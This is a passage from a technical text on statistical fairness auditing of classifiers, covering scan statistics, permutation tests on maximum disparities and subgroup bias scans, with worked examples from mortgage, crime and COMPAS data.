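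The auditor also has to choose whether to search for low approval rates, high ones, or both. If only places with too few approvals matter, the auditor should search only for low rates, which gives more power to find them. If both matter, one search should cover both. Abdurrob and Kulldorff point out that two separate searches at the 5% level have nearly a 10% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

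### Why raw rates mislead

Even with a good list, comparing raw rates can give the wrong answer. In *Fairness by "Where"*, Xie, He and colleagues (2022) tried to overcome the boundary problem by dividing the map in many ways, measuring how much the model's performance varies from area to area in each division, and summarising the results across divisions. Sacharidis and colleagues call the version that averages the variances MeanVar. A lower MeanVar is supposed to mean a fairer model.

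They tested MeanVar on two artificial maps with 10,000 outcomes each, half of them positive. On the fair map, every outcome had a 50% chance of being positive, and the locations came from real mortgage applications in Florida. On the unfair map, the locations were spread evenly over a rectangle, and the left half had twice as many positive outcomes as the right. They divided each map in 100 ways, with between 10 and 40 splits in each direction. MeanVar was 0.0522 for the fair map and 0.0431 for the unfair one, so the fair map scored worse.

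A rough calculation accounts for both numbers. If $n$ people each have probability $r$ of a positive outcome, chance alone gives their observed rate a variance of

$$\frac{r(1-r)}{n}.$$

The positive rates on the unfair map are about 0.67 and 0.33. Each is one-sixth away from the average of 0.5, so the real disparity contributes $(1/6)^2$, or 0.028. A typical cell holds about 16 people, so chance adds roughly $0.22/16 = 0.014$. The total is 0.042, close to the reported value.

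The fair map has no real disparity, so all of the 0.0522 comes from chance. Floridians cluster in cities, so many cells have only a few people. A variance of 0.0522 is about what you'd expect from cells of five people each. If the same fair outcomes had been spread evenly over the map, MeanVar would have been only about 0.016, and the two maps would have come out in the right order.

Xie and colleagues developed their measure to train models that classify crops from satellite images. In these images, cells of the same size contain about the same number of pixels, so the problem largely disappears. It returns when someone applies the measure to people, because the number of people varies between cells.

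Sacharidis and colleagues conclude that MeanVar cannot reliably show whether an algorithm is fair. That is right if the auditor uses one fixed threshold for every map, but an auditor could instead shuffle the outcomes and compare each map's MeanVar with that map's null distribution. Shuffled versions of the fair map should score around 0.05, like the original, while shuffled versions of the unfair map should score around 0.016, far below that map's actual score of 0.0431. So the lack of a null distribution explains much of the failure.

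A permutation test on MeanVar would not help the auditor find the affected places, however. On the mortgage map, the 50 cells that contributed most to MeanVar were all sparse and contained only refusals, and the largest had five applications. To rank places sensibly, a score has to account for how many people each rate is based on.

### Deriving the Bernoulli score

The usual score is a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two explanations fit the data. The Bernoulli version treats each decision as a weighted coin toss. According to SaTScan's bibliography, this version goes back to a 1995 paper by Kulldorff and Nagarwalla and to Kulldorff's 1997 paper on the scan statistic.

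Let the map hold $N$ people, $K$ of whom get a positive decision, and let a candidate region hold $n$ people, of whom $k$ get one. If everyone has the same probability $q$ of a positive decision, the probability of the observed decisions is

$$L_0 = q^K(1-q)^{N-K}.$$

This is largest when $q$ equals the overall rate, $r = K/N$. The competing explanation allows one probability inside the region and another outside:

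$$L_1 = q_{in}^{\,k}(1-q_{in})^{n-k}\; q_{out}^{\,K-k}(1-q_{out})^{(N-n)-(K-k)}.$$

By the same reasoning, this is largest when the two probabilities equal the observed rates, $r_{in} = k/n$ and $r_{out} = (K-k)/(N-n)$. The score is the natural logarithm of the largest $L_1$ divided by the largest $L_0$:

$$\Lambda = k\ln\frac{r_{in}}{r} + (n-k)\ln\frac{1-r_{in}}{1-r} + (K-k)\ln\frac{r_{out}}{r} + (N-n-K+k)\ln\frac{1-r_{out}}{1-r},$$

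where any term with a count of zero is zero. The score is 0 when the rates inside and outside are equal and positive otherwise. It can never be negative, because the second explanation can always copy the first by using the same probability twice. A positive score is therefore not evidence of unfairness by itself.

For moderate gaps in reasonably large regions, $\Lambda$ is about half the square of the gap measured in standard deviations, so it is closely related to the studentised gap. Doubling the number of people in a small region roughly doubles its score, and doubling the gap roughly quadruples it.

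The formula also gives the same score to a region where people do unusually well and one where they do equally badly. To search only for badly treated regions, the auditor sets $\Lambda$ to zero whenever the positive rate is at least as high inside the region as outside.

### Two cells from the mortgage map

In the mortgage data, $N$ is 206,418 and $K$ is 127,286, so $r$ is 0.617. For the northern Californian cell, taking its size as exactly 8,000 applications and its approval rate as 84%, the calculation is:

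| Applications | Number | Logarithm in the formula | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted, inside | 6,720 | 0.3091 | 2,077 |
| Refused, inside | 1,280 | −0.8738 | −1,118 |
| Granted, outside | 120,566 | −0.0147 | −1,774 |
| Refused, outside | 77,852 | 0.0232 | 1,808 |
| Total | 206,418 | | 993 |

Given the rounding in the inputs, the score is about 990. Sacharidis and colleagues report about 1,000.

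For the five refusals in the Iowa cell, only the second term matters:

$$\Lambda \approx 5\ln\frac{1}{0.383} = 4.8.$$

The paper prints 0.96 for this cell, which is the value for a single refusal. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because both 0.96 and the correct value are well below 9.6, the score a cell on this map had to exceed to be significant at the 0.005 level. That threshold comes from recomputing the highest score on many simulated fair maps. A cell with only refusals would need 11 of them to exceed the threshold, while a cell with only approvals would need 20, because approvals are more common and a run of them is less surprising.

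Badly placed boundaries lower the score. Suppose an affected area is small compared with the whole map and its population is evenly spread. If a cell of the same size covers only a share $f$ of the area, the measured gap is about $f$ times the true gap, and the score is about $f^2$ times that of a cell matching the area exactly. The cell that covered 56% of the area in the Atlanta example would get less than a third of the exact match's score. A smaller cell entirely inside the area has the full gap, but its score falls in proportion to the people it leaves out. A larger cell that contains the whole area and four times as many people scores about a quarter as much as the exact match.

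In simulations by Lettich and colleagues, no single grid was best at everything. Cells of 400 to 800 metres were usually best at detecting unfairness, while cells of 50 to 200 metres were best at leaving out people it did not affect. This is the best argument for using several sizes and alignments, since nobody knows the shape of the affected area beforehand. Lettich and colleagues also complain that Sacharidis and colleagues gave no principled way to choose the resolution.

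### What the audits found

Sacharidis and colleagues score every candidate and take the highest score as the test statistic, which avoids a problem with testing each candidate separately. *An up to date review of scan statistics* describes an earlier method that tested many circles separately and plotted every significant one. That method marked some areas as clusters even when the points were completely random.

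A p-value at or below the significance level is the reason to reject fairness. The paper and the slides both state the opposite, that the algorithm is fair if the p-value is below that level. The reported results use the correct rule, but anyone following the paper's written instructions needs to reverse the stated one.

At the 0.005 level, their method passed the fair artificial map and rejected the unfair one, whereas MeanVar had ranked the two in the wrong order. This is encouraging, but one map of each kind is little evidence of how often the method raises false alarms or misses unfairness. Lettich and colleagues note that the paper measured neither the method's detection rate nor how accurately it locates the affected areas.

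On the mortgage map, the method rejected the hypothesis of fairness and found 59 significant cells in the 100 by 50 grid. Most were densely populated, unlike MeanVar's top 50. The Californian cell had the highest score, although its applicants did better than those elsewhere. The paper's search looks for cells where applicants did better as well as cells where they did worse, so the 59 cells are not all places the bank treated badly.

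The Los Angeles audit tested a classifier that the authors had trained themselves. It predicted whether a crime was serious from seven attributes: the time, the police precinct, the type of place, the weapon, and the victim's age, sex and descent. After removing incomplete records, they had 711,852 incidents from 2010 to 2019 and kept 30% for testing. The classifier was right 78% of the time but recognised only 58% of the serious crimes.

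The 20 by 20 grid contained five cells where that rate was significantly different. One of the highest-scoring cells was in Hollywood, where the classifier recognised 51% of almost 3,000 serious crimes. That gap of about seven percentage points scores roughly 31, far more than five refusals in Iowa, because it is based on so many cases. MeanVar's top five cells each contained a single serious crime that the classifier missed.

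Of the 2,000 squares on the mortgage map, 700 were significant at the 0.005 level. Many covered the same ground, so Sacharidis and colleagues went through the centres in turn, kept the highest-scoring square at each, and were left with 28 that did not overlap. One of the smallest, near Tampa, Florida, held 473 applications, and the largest, centred on Orlando, held 4,783.

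## Running the permutation test on the largest disparity

On the mortgage map, a cell had to score more than 9.6 to be significant at the 0.005 level. A score of about 3.9 would have been enough if the auditor had chosen one large cell in advance and tested only that cell. The higher threshold accounts for searching the whole map, and the auditor finds this threshold by repeating the search on shuffled data.

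### The steps

Before starting, the auditor needs a fixed list of candidates, a score such as the likelihood ratio, and a shuffle that matches the hypothesis. The test then goes as follows:

1. Score every candidate on the real data.
2. Keep the largest score, $T_{obs}$.
3. Shuffle the decisions once among all the people, leaving everyone's location and attributes unchanged.
4. Score every candidate again on the shuffled data and keep the largest score, whichever candidate it comes from.
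5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh shuffles until there are $B$ shuffled maxima, $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
6. Count the shuffled maxima that are at least as large as the real one, and calculate the p-value by the same rule as for a single group, $\hat{p} = (1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{obs}\})/(B + 1)$.

The auditor rejects the hypothesis of fairness if $\hat{p}$ is at most $\alpha$.

Lettich and colleagues use each shuffle of the model's predictions to score every combination of cells in every grid, and add only the largest score to the null distribution. Sacharidis and colleagues write the formula differently. They simulate $w-1$ fair maps, and if the real map has the $k$-th highest maximum among all $w$ maps, the p-value is $k/w$. With 999 simulated maps and the real one in third place, the p-value is 0.003, the same as the formula above gives.

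The candidates' scores must be comparable, because the test uses only the largest. If the scores were raw gaps in approval rates, the largest gap on the mortgage map would come from a tiny cell where every application was refused. Most shuffled maps would contain such cells too, so the p-value would usually be large, however badly the bank treated a big city. The test would still not raise too many false alarms, but it would have almost no power.

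### Finishing the 20-applicant example

In the loan example, the four refusals in District A had a p-value of 0.043 for an auditor who had chosen that district in advance. An auditor who chose it after looking at all five districts has to run the same search on each shuffle. The first row below shows one way the ten approvals could have fallen in the real data, and the other rows show three possible shuffles.

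| Data set | A | B | C | D | E | Largest gap | At least 0.625? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.625 (A) | Yes |
| Shuffle 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.313 (B) | No |
| Shuffle 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.625 (C) | Yes |
| Shuffle 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.313 (A and D) | No |

In shuffle 2, District A does better than average, but the shuffle still counts against the finding because District C gets no approvals.

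With only 20 people, it is possible to count every arrangement. For each district, 8,008 arrangements leave it without approvals, which makes 40,040 for the five districts. This total counts an arrangement twice if it leaves two districts without approvals. There are ten pairs of districts, and for each pair the approvals can go to the other 12 people in $\binom{12}{10} = 66$ ways. Three districts cannot all go without, because the remaining eight people could not hold ten approvals. The p-value is therefore

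$$\frac{5 \times 8{,}008 - 10 \times 66}{184{,}756} = \frac{39{,}380}{184{,}756} = 0.213.$$

The full null distribution of the largest gap is:

| Fewest approvals in any district | Arrangements | Share of all arrangements | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39,380 | 0.213 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 137,600 | 0.745 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 7,776 | 0.042 | 0 |

So chance alone leaves at least one district without approvals about one time in five, which means the result that looked significant is not unusual. If the auditor would also have objected to a district where everyone was approved, the p-value rises to 0.334, compared with 0.087 for a district chosen in advance.

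With ten approvals among these 20 people, even the largest possible gap has a p-value of 0.213, so no pattern of decisions could have been significant at the 5% level. Searching through five districts requires more data than this.

### Why the auditor compares maxima with maxima

Suppose the auditor picks the worst district but compares its gap with the null distribution for District A alone. Whenever any district has no approvals, the p-value is 0.043 and the auditor rejects. With a fair classifier, this happens 21% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because the auditor searched five districts in the real data but only one in each shuffle. Taking the largest gap across all five districts in each shuffle corrects this.

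The method also accounts for overlap between candidates without any extra calculation. Suppose we add a postcode that contains the same four people as District A. Its score always equals District A's, so adding it never changes the maximum, and the p-value stays at 0.213. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, would give 0.217 for the original five candidates and 0.260 for six. Adding a candidate that shares only some of its people with an existing one raises the p-value less than adding one that shares none, because overlapping candidates often score highly on the same shuffles.

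The mortgage map shows how large this effect can be. For one large cell chosen in advance, the probability of a score above 9.6 is about one in 85,000. Dividing 0.005 by that probability suggests that the search was equivalent to roughly 400 independent tests. The grid had 5,000 cells, but many were empty or held too few applications to reach such a score.

A permutation test on the largest disparity corrects only for the search that found it. In *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) look for subgroups of a protected class, such as young Black defendants, who fare worse than similar people outside the class. For each permutation, they shuffle who belongs to the class and rerun the whole subgroup search. The score needed for significance differs between classes, so they run a separate permutation test for each one. An auditor who tests race,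 sex and age this way has run three tests, each with its own chance of a false alarm, and must also correct for running several tests.

Boxer and colleagues' null hypothesis is that class membership makes no difference among people with the same other attributes, but permuting membership across the whole data set also removes any link between the class and those attributes. If Black defendants in the data are younger on average, they no longer are after the shuffle. The real data can therefore differ from the shuffled data even if the classifier is fair. Boxer and colleagues estimate what each person's result would be without bias by reweighting people outside the class to resemble those inside it. This is easier on shuffled data, where the two groups already resemble each other, so the real scores may contain more estimation error than the shuffled ones, which could cause false alarms. Shuffling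 membership only among people with similar attributes would reduce the problem, though with many attributes there may be too few similar people to shuffle.

### Why the error rate holds for any number of shuffles

The guarantee does not require a large $B$. Suppose the null hypothesis is true.

1. By exchangeability, the real data and the $B$ shuffles are $B+1$ random draws from the same list of arrangements, and nothing but the label "real" distinguishes one of them from the rest.
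2. The search turns each data set into one number, its maximum. Because the auditor treats every data set in the same way, the real maximum is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.
3. Let $k$ be $\alpha(B+1)$, rounded down. The p-value is at most $\alpha$ only if at most $k$ of the $B+1$ maxima, including the real one, are as large as the real one or larger. Only the top $k$ places in the ranking can satisfy this.
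4. The probability that the real maximum is in one of those places is at most $k/(B+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$.

With 19 shuffles and $\alpha = 0.05$, for example, $k$ is 1, so the auditor rejects only if the real maximum is larger than all 19 shuffled maxima, which happens with probability 1/20. With nine shuffles, $k$ is 0 and the test never rejects. Tied maxima can only make the p-value larger, so they lower the false alarm rate. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) points out that the only drawback of using few shuffles is a loss of power.

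The proof does not depend on how many candidates there are, how much they overlap or how the auditor scores them. The search doesn't have to find the true maximum either. Many subgroup searches start from random points and may miss the highest-scoring subgroup, but the test is still valid if the auditor runs the same procedure on every data set. If the auditor uses 100 random starts on the real data and ten on each shuffle, step 2 fails, because the extra starts make a high score more likely on the real data.

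*Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) gives a full proof for random shuffles, including a condition that is easy to overlook. Every permitted shuffle must be reversible by a permitted shuffle, and two permitted shuffles in a row must also amount to a permitted shuffle. Shuffling everyone meets this condition, as does shuffling within departments or outcome classes. "Balanced" shuffles, which draw half of each new group from each of the original groups, violate it. Some researchers have used them because the result looks well mixed, but the differences between the original groups cancel out, so the shuffled gaps are too small and the test rejects too often.

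### Why the p-value is never zero

The formula adds one to both the numerator and the denominator to count the real data set, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, or 0.001 with 999 shuffles. Listing every arrangement would not give a p-value of zero either, because the list would include the real arrangement.

Many programs leave out both ones and report the share of shuffles that match or exceed the real value. Phipson and Smyth show that, for a statistic without ties, the false alarm rate is then

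$$\frac{\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1}{B + 1},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. At $\alpha = 0.05$ this is 9.5% with 20 shuffles, 5.9% with 100 and 5.1% with 1,000. For a single test with many shuffles, the error hardly matters.

P-values of zero become a serious problem when someone tests many groups separately. With $B$ shuffles, each test of a fair classifier has a probability of $1/(B+1)$ of returning a p-value of zero, and corrections that multiply p-values leave a zero unchanged. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each would produce about 30 zeros even if none of the genes had an effect. With the same number of shuffles per group, an audit of the 2,592 groups that Himmelreich and colleagues describe would produce two or three.

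The mistake also appears in the literature on scan statistics. *Spatial Autoregressive Models for Scan Statistic* (Ahmed, Cucala and Genin, 2019) gives the p-value as $1 - R/(M+1)$, where $M$ is the number of shuffles and $R$ is the real maximum's rank among all $M+1$ values, counting up from the smallest. If the real maximum is the largest, $R$ is $M+1$ and the p-value is zero. With the paper's 999 shuffles, a test at the 5% level would have a false alarm rate of 5.1%, so the effect on its results should be small. Replacing $R$ with $R-1$ corrects the formula.

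Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator makes the p-value slightly too large, because a random shuffle occasionally reproduces the original arrangement. The error matters only when there are few possible arrangements. For two groups of five people and 100 shuffles, none as extreme as the real data, Phipson and Smyth calculate an exact p-value of 0.0080, while the formula gives 0.0099.

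### How many shuffles to run

Although any $B$ keeps the false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$, a small one makes the result depend on luck. If $p$ is the p-value that an unlimited number of shuffles would give, the estimate from $B$ shuffles has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{B}}.$$

For a true p-value of 0.05 and 999 shuffles, the standard error of the estimated p-value is 0.007, so the reported value will usually lie between 0.036 and 0.064. Two auditors with the same data and method could easily disagree about whether the disparity is significant.

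Stoepker and Castro (2024), in *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values*, calculate that when the true p-value is 0.06, a test with 1,000 shuffles wrongly reports significance at the 5% level 7.8% of the time. Two auditors who each ran 1,000 shuffles on the same data would therefore reach different conclusions about 14% of the time.

This does not contradict the proof, which concerns the false alarm rate over all the data sets a fair classifier might produce. When the true p-value for a data set is just above 0.05, an unlucky set of shuffles can make the test wrongly reject, and when it is just below, the test can wrongly fail to reject. With a true p-value of 0.04 and 1,000 shuffles, the test fails to reject about 7% of the time. The two kinds of error offset each other in the overall rate, but the verdict on a particular lender can still depend on the shuffles.

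| Shuffles | Smallest possible p-value | Standard error at a true p-value of 0.05 | Chance of wrongly reporting significance at a true p-value of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.022 | 28% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 8% |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | Below 0.01% |

These numbers end in nines so that $\alpha(B+1)$ is a whole number. At the 5% level, the false alarm rate is exactly 5% with 999 shuffles if there are no ties, and slightly lower with 1,000.

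An auditor should generally run 9,999 shuffles if time allows. If each search is slow, 999 are enough for a clear result, such as a p-value of 0.4 or 0.001. A stricter significance level requires more shuffles. At the 0.005 level, rejection is impossible with fewer than 199, and with exactly 199 the real maximum has to be larger than the maximum from every shuffle.

Deciding when to stop by watching the results is risky. Stoepker and Castro imagine an analyst who plans 1,000 simulations for a scan statistic, sees that none of the first 30 exceeds the real value, and is tempted to stop. If the true p-value were 0.05, this would still happen with probability $0.95^{30}$, or 21%. Bringing that probability below one in 100,000 takes 225 shuffles with none exceeding the real value. An auditor who wants to stop early needs one of the methods designed for it.

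The auditor should decide beforehand how to handle a borderline result. For example, the rule might be that any p-value between 0.02 and 0.08 after 999 shuffles leads to a run of 99,999, whose result is final. Stoepker and Castro show that if such a rule gives a different verdict from unlimited shuffling with probability at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the data, its overall false alarm rate is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$. No rule can guarantee a small $\varepsilon$ with a limited number of shuffles, because the true p-value may lie almost exactly on the threshold. In that case the auditor should report the p-value with its standard error and give little weight to which side of the threshold it fell on, since the evidence at 0.049 is practically the same as at 0.051.

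The audit report should also state $B$ and the seed, the number that initializes the random number generator. Anyone with the seed, the data and the same software can then reproduce the shuffles. Fixing the seed in advance also prevents the auditor from trying several and reporting the most convenient result. If the true p-value is 0.06, an auditor who tries ten seeds with 999 shuffles each has a better than even chance of getting at least one "significant" result.

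Readers need to know $B$, the number of shuffles, to interpret very small p-values. A p-value of 0.001 from 999 shuffles means only that the real maximum was larger than every shuffled one, so two audits with this p-value may have evidence of very different strength. For example, the northern Californian cell scored about 990, a hundred times the threshold, and its p-value would be $1/(B+1)$ for any number of shuffles an auditor could run.

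### Mistakes that invalidate the test

The most common mistakes favor the real data over the shuffled data. One is to choose candidates after seeing the outcomes, like the auditor who drew a boundary around the eight refusals on the 16-person map. Anything else that defines the statistic should also be chosen without looking at the outcomes. Jafta and colleagues compare people with similar merits in different places, which requires models of how merit and protected status vary across the map. They fit those models without using the outcomes, so they can keep the models fixed while generating new outcomes. Their model of a fair world does use the observed outcomes, and they acknowledge that this makes the false alarm rate approximate.

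Another mistake is to search the real data but not the shuffles. An auditor might scan 40 grids, find the most extreme cell and recompute only that cell's score on each shuffle. The same comparison gave a 21% false alarm rate with just five districts. The mistake is less obvious when the auditor tries several size limits or age bands on the real data but uses only the best one on the shuffles.

A third mistake is to shuffle separately for each region. If the auditor then reports the smallest of the separate p-values, the result isn't corrected for the search. Taking the maximum across the separate shuffles does correct for the search, but it ignores how the candidates' scores move together. In the 20-applicant example, this would give $1 - (1-0.043)^5$, or 0.199, slightly below the correct 0.213, because it ignores that an approval in one district leaves fewer for the others. If the list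 contained every district twice under different names, separate shuffles would give 0.358, while the correct answer would still be 0.213. When candidates overlap heavily, this mistake can hide real unfairness by making the p-value too large.

An auditor can check for most of these mistakes by running the complete audit on data that are fair by construction. In each trial, the auditor shuffles the real decisions once, treats the result as the real data, and carries out every step, including any choices made along the way. Over 200 trials, about 5% or fewer should be significant at the 5% level, give or take 1.5 percentage points, so a 21% false alarm rate would be easy to detect.

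## Searching subgroups defined by combinations of attributes

The mortgage and crime audits covered only a few thousand cells or squares, so each could be scored on every simulated map. Combinations of attributes such as age, sex and income can produce millions of subgroups, so the auditor needs a way to look for the highest score without scoring every subgroup. Zhang and Neill's bias scan does this for subgroups where a classifier's predicted probabilities are wrong. Boxer and colleagues adapted it to look for members of a protected class who fare worse than similar people outside the class.

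### How many subgroups there are

In both methods, the auditor defines a subgroup by choosing a set of values for each attribute. One subgroup might be people in the two youngest age bands with low incomes, of either sex and from any region. An attribute with five values has $2^5 - 1 = 31$ non-empty sets of values. One of these is the full set, and choosing it means ignoring the attribute. Four such attributes give

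$$31^4 = 923{,}521$$

subgroups, and a fifth attribute raises the number to 28,629,151.

If the auditor could only pick a single value of each attribute or ignore the attribute, four attributes would give just $6^4 = 1{,}296$ subgroups. The larger search is useful when a classifier is slightly wrong about several values, because they may offer enough evidence together even if none does alone.

Some real searches are small. Both papers use data on 6,172 defendants whom COMPAS had scored. When Boxer and colleagues look for bias against Black defendants, race defines the protected class, which leaves four attributes to search: sex, age (under 25 or not), charge (misdemeanour or felony) and prior offences (none, one to five, or six or more). These give $3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 7 = 189$ subgroups. A computer could easily score them all, but adding attributes or using finer bands would soon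 make that impossible.

The methods need attributes with a limited number of values, so the auditor has to divide ages and incomes into bands. Like grid lines on a map, the cut points affect which problems the search can find. A band from 18 to 40 can hide a problem that affects only people under 25. As with regions, the auditor should choose the bands before seeing the outcomes.

### The odds-multiplier score

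The bias scan starts from each person's predicted probability $\hat p_i$ and actual outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 otherwise. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Under the null hypothesis, the true odds equal the predicted odds for everyone. Under the alternative, the true odds inside some subgroup $S$ are $q$ times the predicted odds. If $q$ is 2, a prediction of 50% should have been 67%, and a prediction of 90% should have been 95%.

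The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, using whichever $q$ fits the subgroup best:

$$F(S) = \max_q \sum_{i \in S} \left[\, y_i \ln q - \ln(1 - \hat p_i + q\hat p_i) \,\right].$$

Like the Bernoulli score for maps, it rises with the size of the gap and the number of people. But it compares a subgroup's outcomes with the predictions for that subgroup, so people outside the subgroup don't affect it. The auditor allows only values of $q$ above 1 to find people whose probabilities are too low, and only values below 1 to find people whose probabilities are too high.

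### Finding the best values of one attribute

For any fixed $q$, the score is a sum with one term per person. Each value of an attribute therefore contributes a fixed amount, positive or negative, regardless of which other values are in the set. The best set for that $q$ contains exactly the values with positive amounts. As $q$ changes, the best set changes only when some value's amount crosses zero, so the auditor needs to score only one set between each pair of neighbouring crossings. This method is called fast subset scanning.

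Suppose a lender's model gives each of 400 applicants a 50% chance of repaying. The applicants fall into four age bands of 100, and 66 people repay in band A, 62 in B, 54 in C and 40 in D. The amounts for the first three bands are positive when $q$ is between 1 and an upper limit of 3.96 for A, 2.72 for B and 1.38 for C. Band D's amount is positive only when $q$ is below 1, because its members repaid less often than the model predicted.

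| Range of $q$ | Best set in that range | People | Share who repaid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1, while D's amount is positive | D | 100 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 1.38 | A, B and C | 300 | 0.61 | 6.9 |
| 1.38 to 2.72 | A and B | 200 | 0.64 | 7.9 |
| 2.72 to 3.96 | A | 100 | 0.66 | 5.2 |

The highest-scoring set is A and B together, with $q$ at 1.78. Four bands have 15 non-empty sets, but the auditor had to score only four of them because none of the other 11 can score higher.

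Boxer and colleagues give a limit of seven sets to score for an attribute with four values. Each value's amount can cross zero at two points, so four values have at most eight crossings, with seven intervals between them. The example had fewer because all four amounts are zero at $q = 1$, so the four bands share that crossing. In general, at most $2n - 1$ sets need scoring for an attribute with $n$ values, or $n$ when the values share a crossing. For the ten COMPAS risk scores, the limit is 19 sets instead of 1,023.

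The auditor can add a complexity penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each value in the set. The values then no longer share a crossing. With a penalty of 1, the score for A and B falls from 7.9 to 5.9, and the score for A alone falls from 5.2 to 4.2. Adding band C always lowers the penalized score, because C's own score is only 0.3. The penalty keeps the search from adding values that barely raise the score, which makes the subgroups easier to describe. An attribute carries no penalty if all its values are included, because it then doesn't help define the subgroup. Zhang and Neill also exempt attributes with only one value included.

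### Moving between attributes

The shortcut finds the best set for one attribute while the others stay fixed. To search several attributes, the scan goes through these steps:

1. Start with a subgroup, such as the whole data set.
2. Pick an attribute at random and find its best set of values, keeping the current choices for the other attributes.
3. Adopt that set if it raises the score.
4. Repeat with another attribute until no change to any single attribute raises the score.
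5. Start again from a randomly chosen subgroup, and after many starts keep the highest score found.

Going once through four attributes with five values each requires computing at most 36 scores. The score never falls during a run, so each run ends at a peak, but a higher peak may exist elsewhere. Suppose the lender's model underestimates young men and older women but overestimates young women and older men. A search that has reached older women cannot improve by changing only the age or only the sex, because either change brings in people whom the model overestimates. If the error for young men is larger, the search has stopped at the wrong subgroup. A random restart gives the search another chance to find young men.

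The significance test remains valid even if the search misses the highest peak, as long as the auditor runs the same search, with the same number of restarts, on every simulated data set. But missing the peak reduces the test's power. If each start has a 30% chance of reaching the biased subgroup, one start misses it 70% of the time, while ten starts all miss it only 3% of the time. More restarts also raise the scores on the simulated data, but a fair data set has no single strong peak for the search to miss, so adding restarts usually increases power overall.

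Zhang and Neill simulate outcomes from the predicted probabilities instead of shuffling. If the auditor has fitted those probabilities to the outcomes under audit, the model has also fitted some of the chance variation in the real data, so the auditor should refit it to each simulated data set before scanning. Otherwise the model will fit the simulated data worse than the real data, and the test will miss some real errors.

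### What the bias scan found

Zhang and Neill first tested the scan on artificial data with four attributes of six values each, which give almost 16 million subgroups. They multiplied the true odds by about 4.5 for 100 people and compared the scan with a lasso regression, which sets most coefficients to zero and keeps the strongest. The regression looked for patterns in the classifier's errors across all combinations of two, three or four attribute values. The researchers set both methods to give false alarms 5% of the time.

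The lasso detected the error more often than the bias scan when all 100 affected people shared one combination of two or three values. When the same number of people were spread over several related combinations, the lasso detected the error only about 25% of the time, compared with 60% for the scan. With eight combinations of three values, the scan found 75% of the affected people on average, and 80% of the people it flagged were affected. The corresponding figures for the lasso were 35% and 45%. The comparison favours the scan somewhat, because the affected people formed the kind of subgroup it searches for.

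COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so Zhang and Neill estimated a probability of reoffending for each score from the data. The scan therefore tested whether people with the same score reoffend equally often regardless of their other attributes, and found that they do not. Among the 1,215 defendants with more than five prior offences, the reoffending rate estimated from their scores was 60%, but 72% reoffended, while among the 2,085 with no prior offences, the estimated rate was 38% and 29% reoffended.

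The researchers then refitted the probabilities to take prior offences into account and ran the scan again. It found two more subgroups:

- Of the 1,101 men under 25, 60% reoffended, compared with a prediction of 50% (p < 0.005).
- Of 202 women charged with misdemeanours and with COMPAS scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10, 21% reoffended, compared with a prediction of 38% (p = 0.035).

The result for young men is convincing, but the one for women is weaker than it looks. Searching for probabilities that are too high or too low takes two scans, and doubling the p-value to account for both gives 0.07. There is also no obvious reason why COMPAS should be inaccurate for women with scores of 3 and 6 but not 4 and 5. The scan probably picked some of those scores because of chance variation, even with a complexity penalty. Without the penalty, the subgroup's definition also included race and prior offences.

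A subgroup found through a large search needs a much higher score to be distinguished from chance than one chosen in advance. For a subgroup chosen in advance, chance would produce a score as high as the women's 16 far less than once in a million times, but in this search it produced a score that high about once in 29 times.

Zhang and Neill also scanned a public data set on loan delinquency, using predictions from a lasso regression. The most overestimated subgroup was 825 borrowers who had used more than 15% of their credit limit and had been 30–59 days late, 60–89 days late and 90 or more days late at least once each. The model predicted that 90% would become delinquent, and 79% did (p < 0.01). This group made up 1.7% of all borrowers but 470 of the 496 that the model ranked in the riskiest 1%. After the researchers corrected the odds, only 286 of the group remained in the riskiest 1%.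 The correction would therefore matter to a lender that ranks its customers, even though the predicted and actual delinquency rates are both very high.

The odds-multiplier score can miss errors that cancel out. In the same data, the model's average prediction for another subgroup, 61%, was exactly right, but its predictions were too low for the safer members and too high for the riskier ones. Zhang and Neill found this subgroup with a modified scan that looks for subgroups with more classification errors than the predictions imply.

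As a check, they searched half of the data for subgroups, then examined those same subgroups in the other half. The errors there were in the same direction but smaller, as expected if the errors are real but the search favours subgroups where chance has exaggerated them. They don't report how much the errors shrank, so we cannot tell how much of a typical finding was due to chance.

### Comparing people inside and outside a protected class

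The bias scan tests calibration, not equal treatment, so it can fail to detect that a court's tool wrongly flags Black women as high-risk more often than other women with the same records.

Boxer and colleagues therefore developed the Conditional Bias Scan. The auditor names a protected class, and the scan compares each of its subgroups with the matching subgroup outside the class. For example, it compares young Black men with young men who are not Black. The scan can test two kinds of fairness. Separation means that people with the same true outcome get the same predictions, as with equal false positive rates. Sufficiency means that people with the same prediction have the same outcomes.

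The matching people may still differ in other ways. If young Black men in the data have more prior offences, a simple comparison of rates would mix the effect of race with the effect of those offences. To audit false positive rates, Boxer and colleagues keep only the people who did not reoffend and estimate what each class member's result would be if membership made no difference:

1. Using everyone in the original data, fit a model of the probability $\pi$ that a person with given attributes belongs to the protected class.
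2. Give each person outside the class a weight of $\pi/(1-\pi)$. Someone whose attributes imply an 80% chance of membership gets a weight of 4, and someone with a 20% chance gets 0.25. The weighted outsiders then resemble the class.
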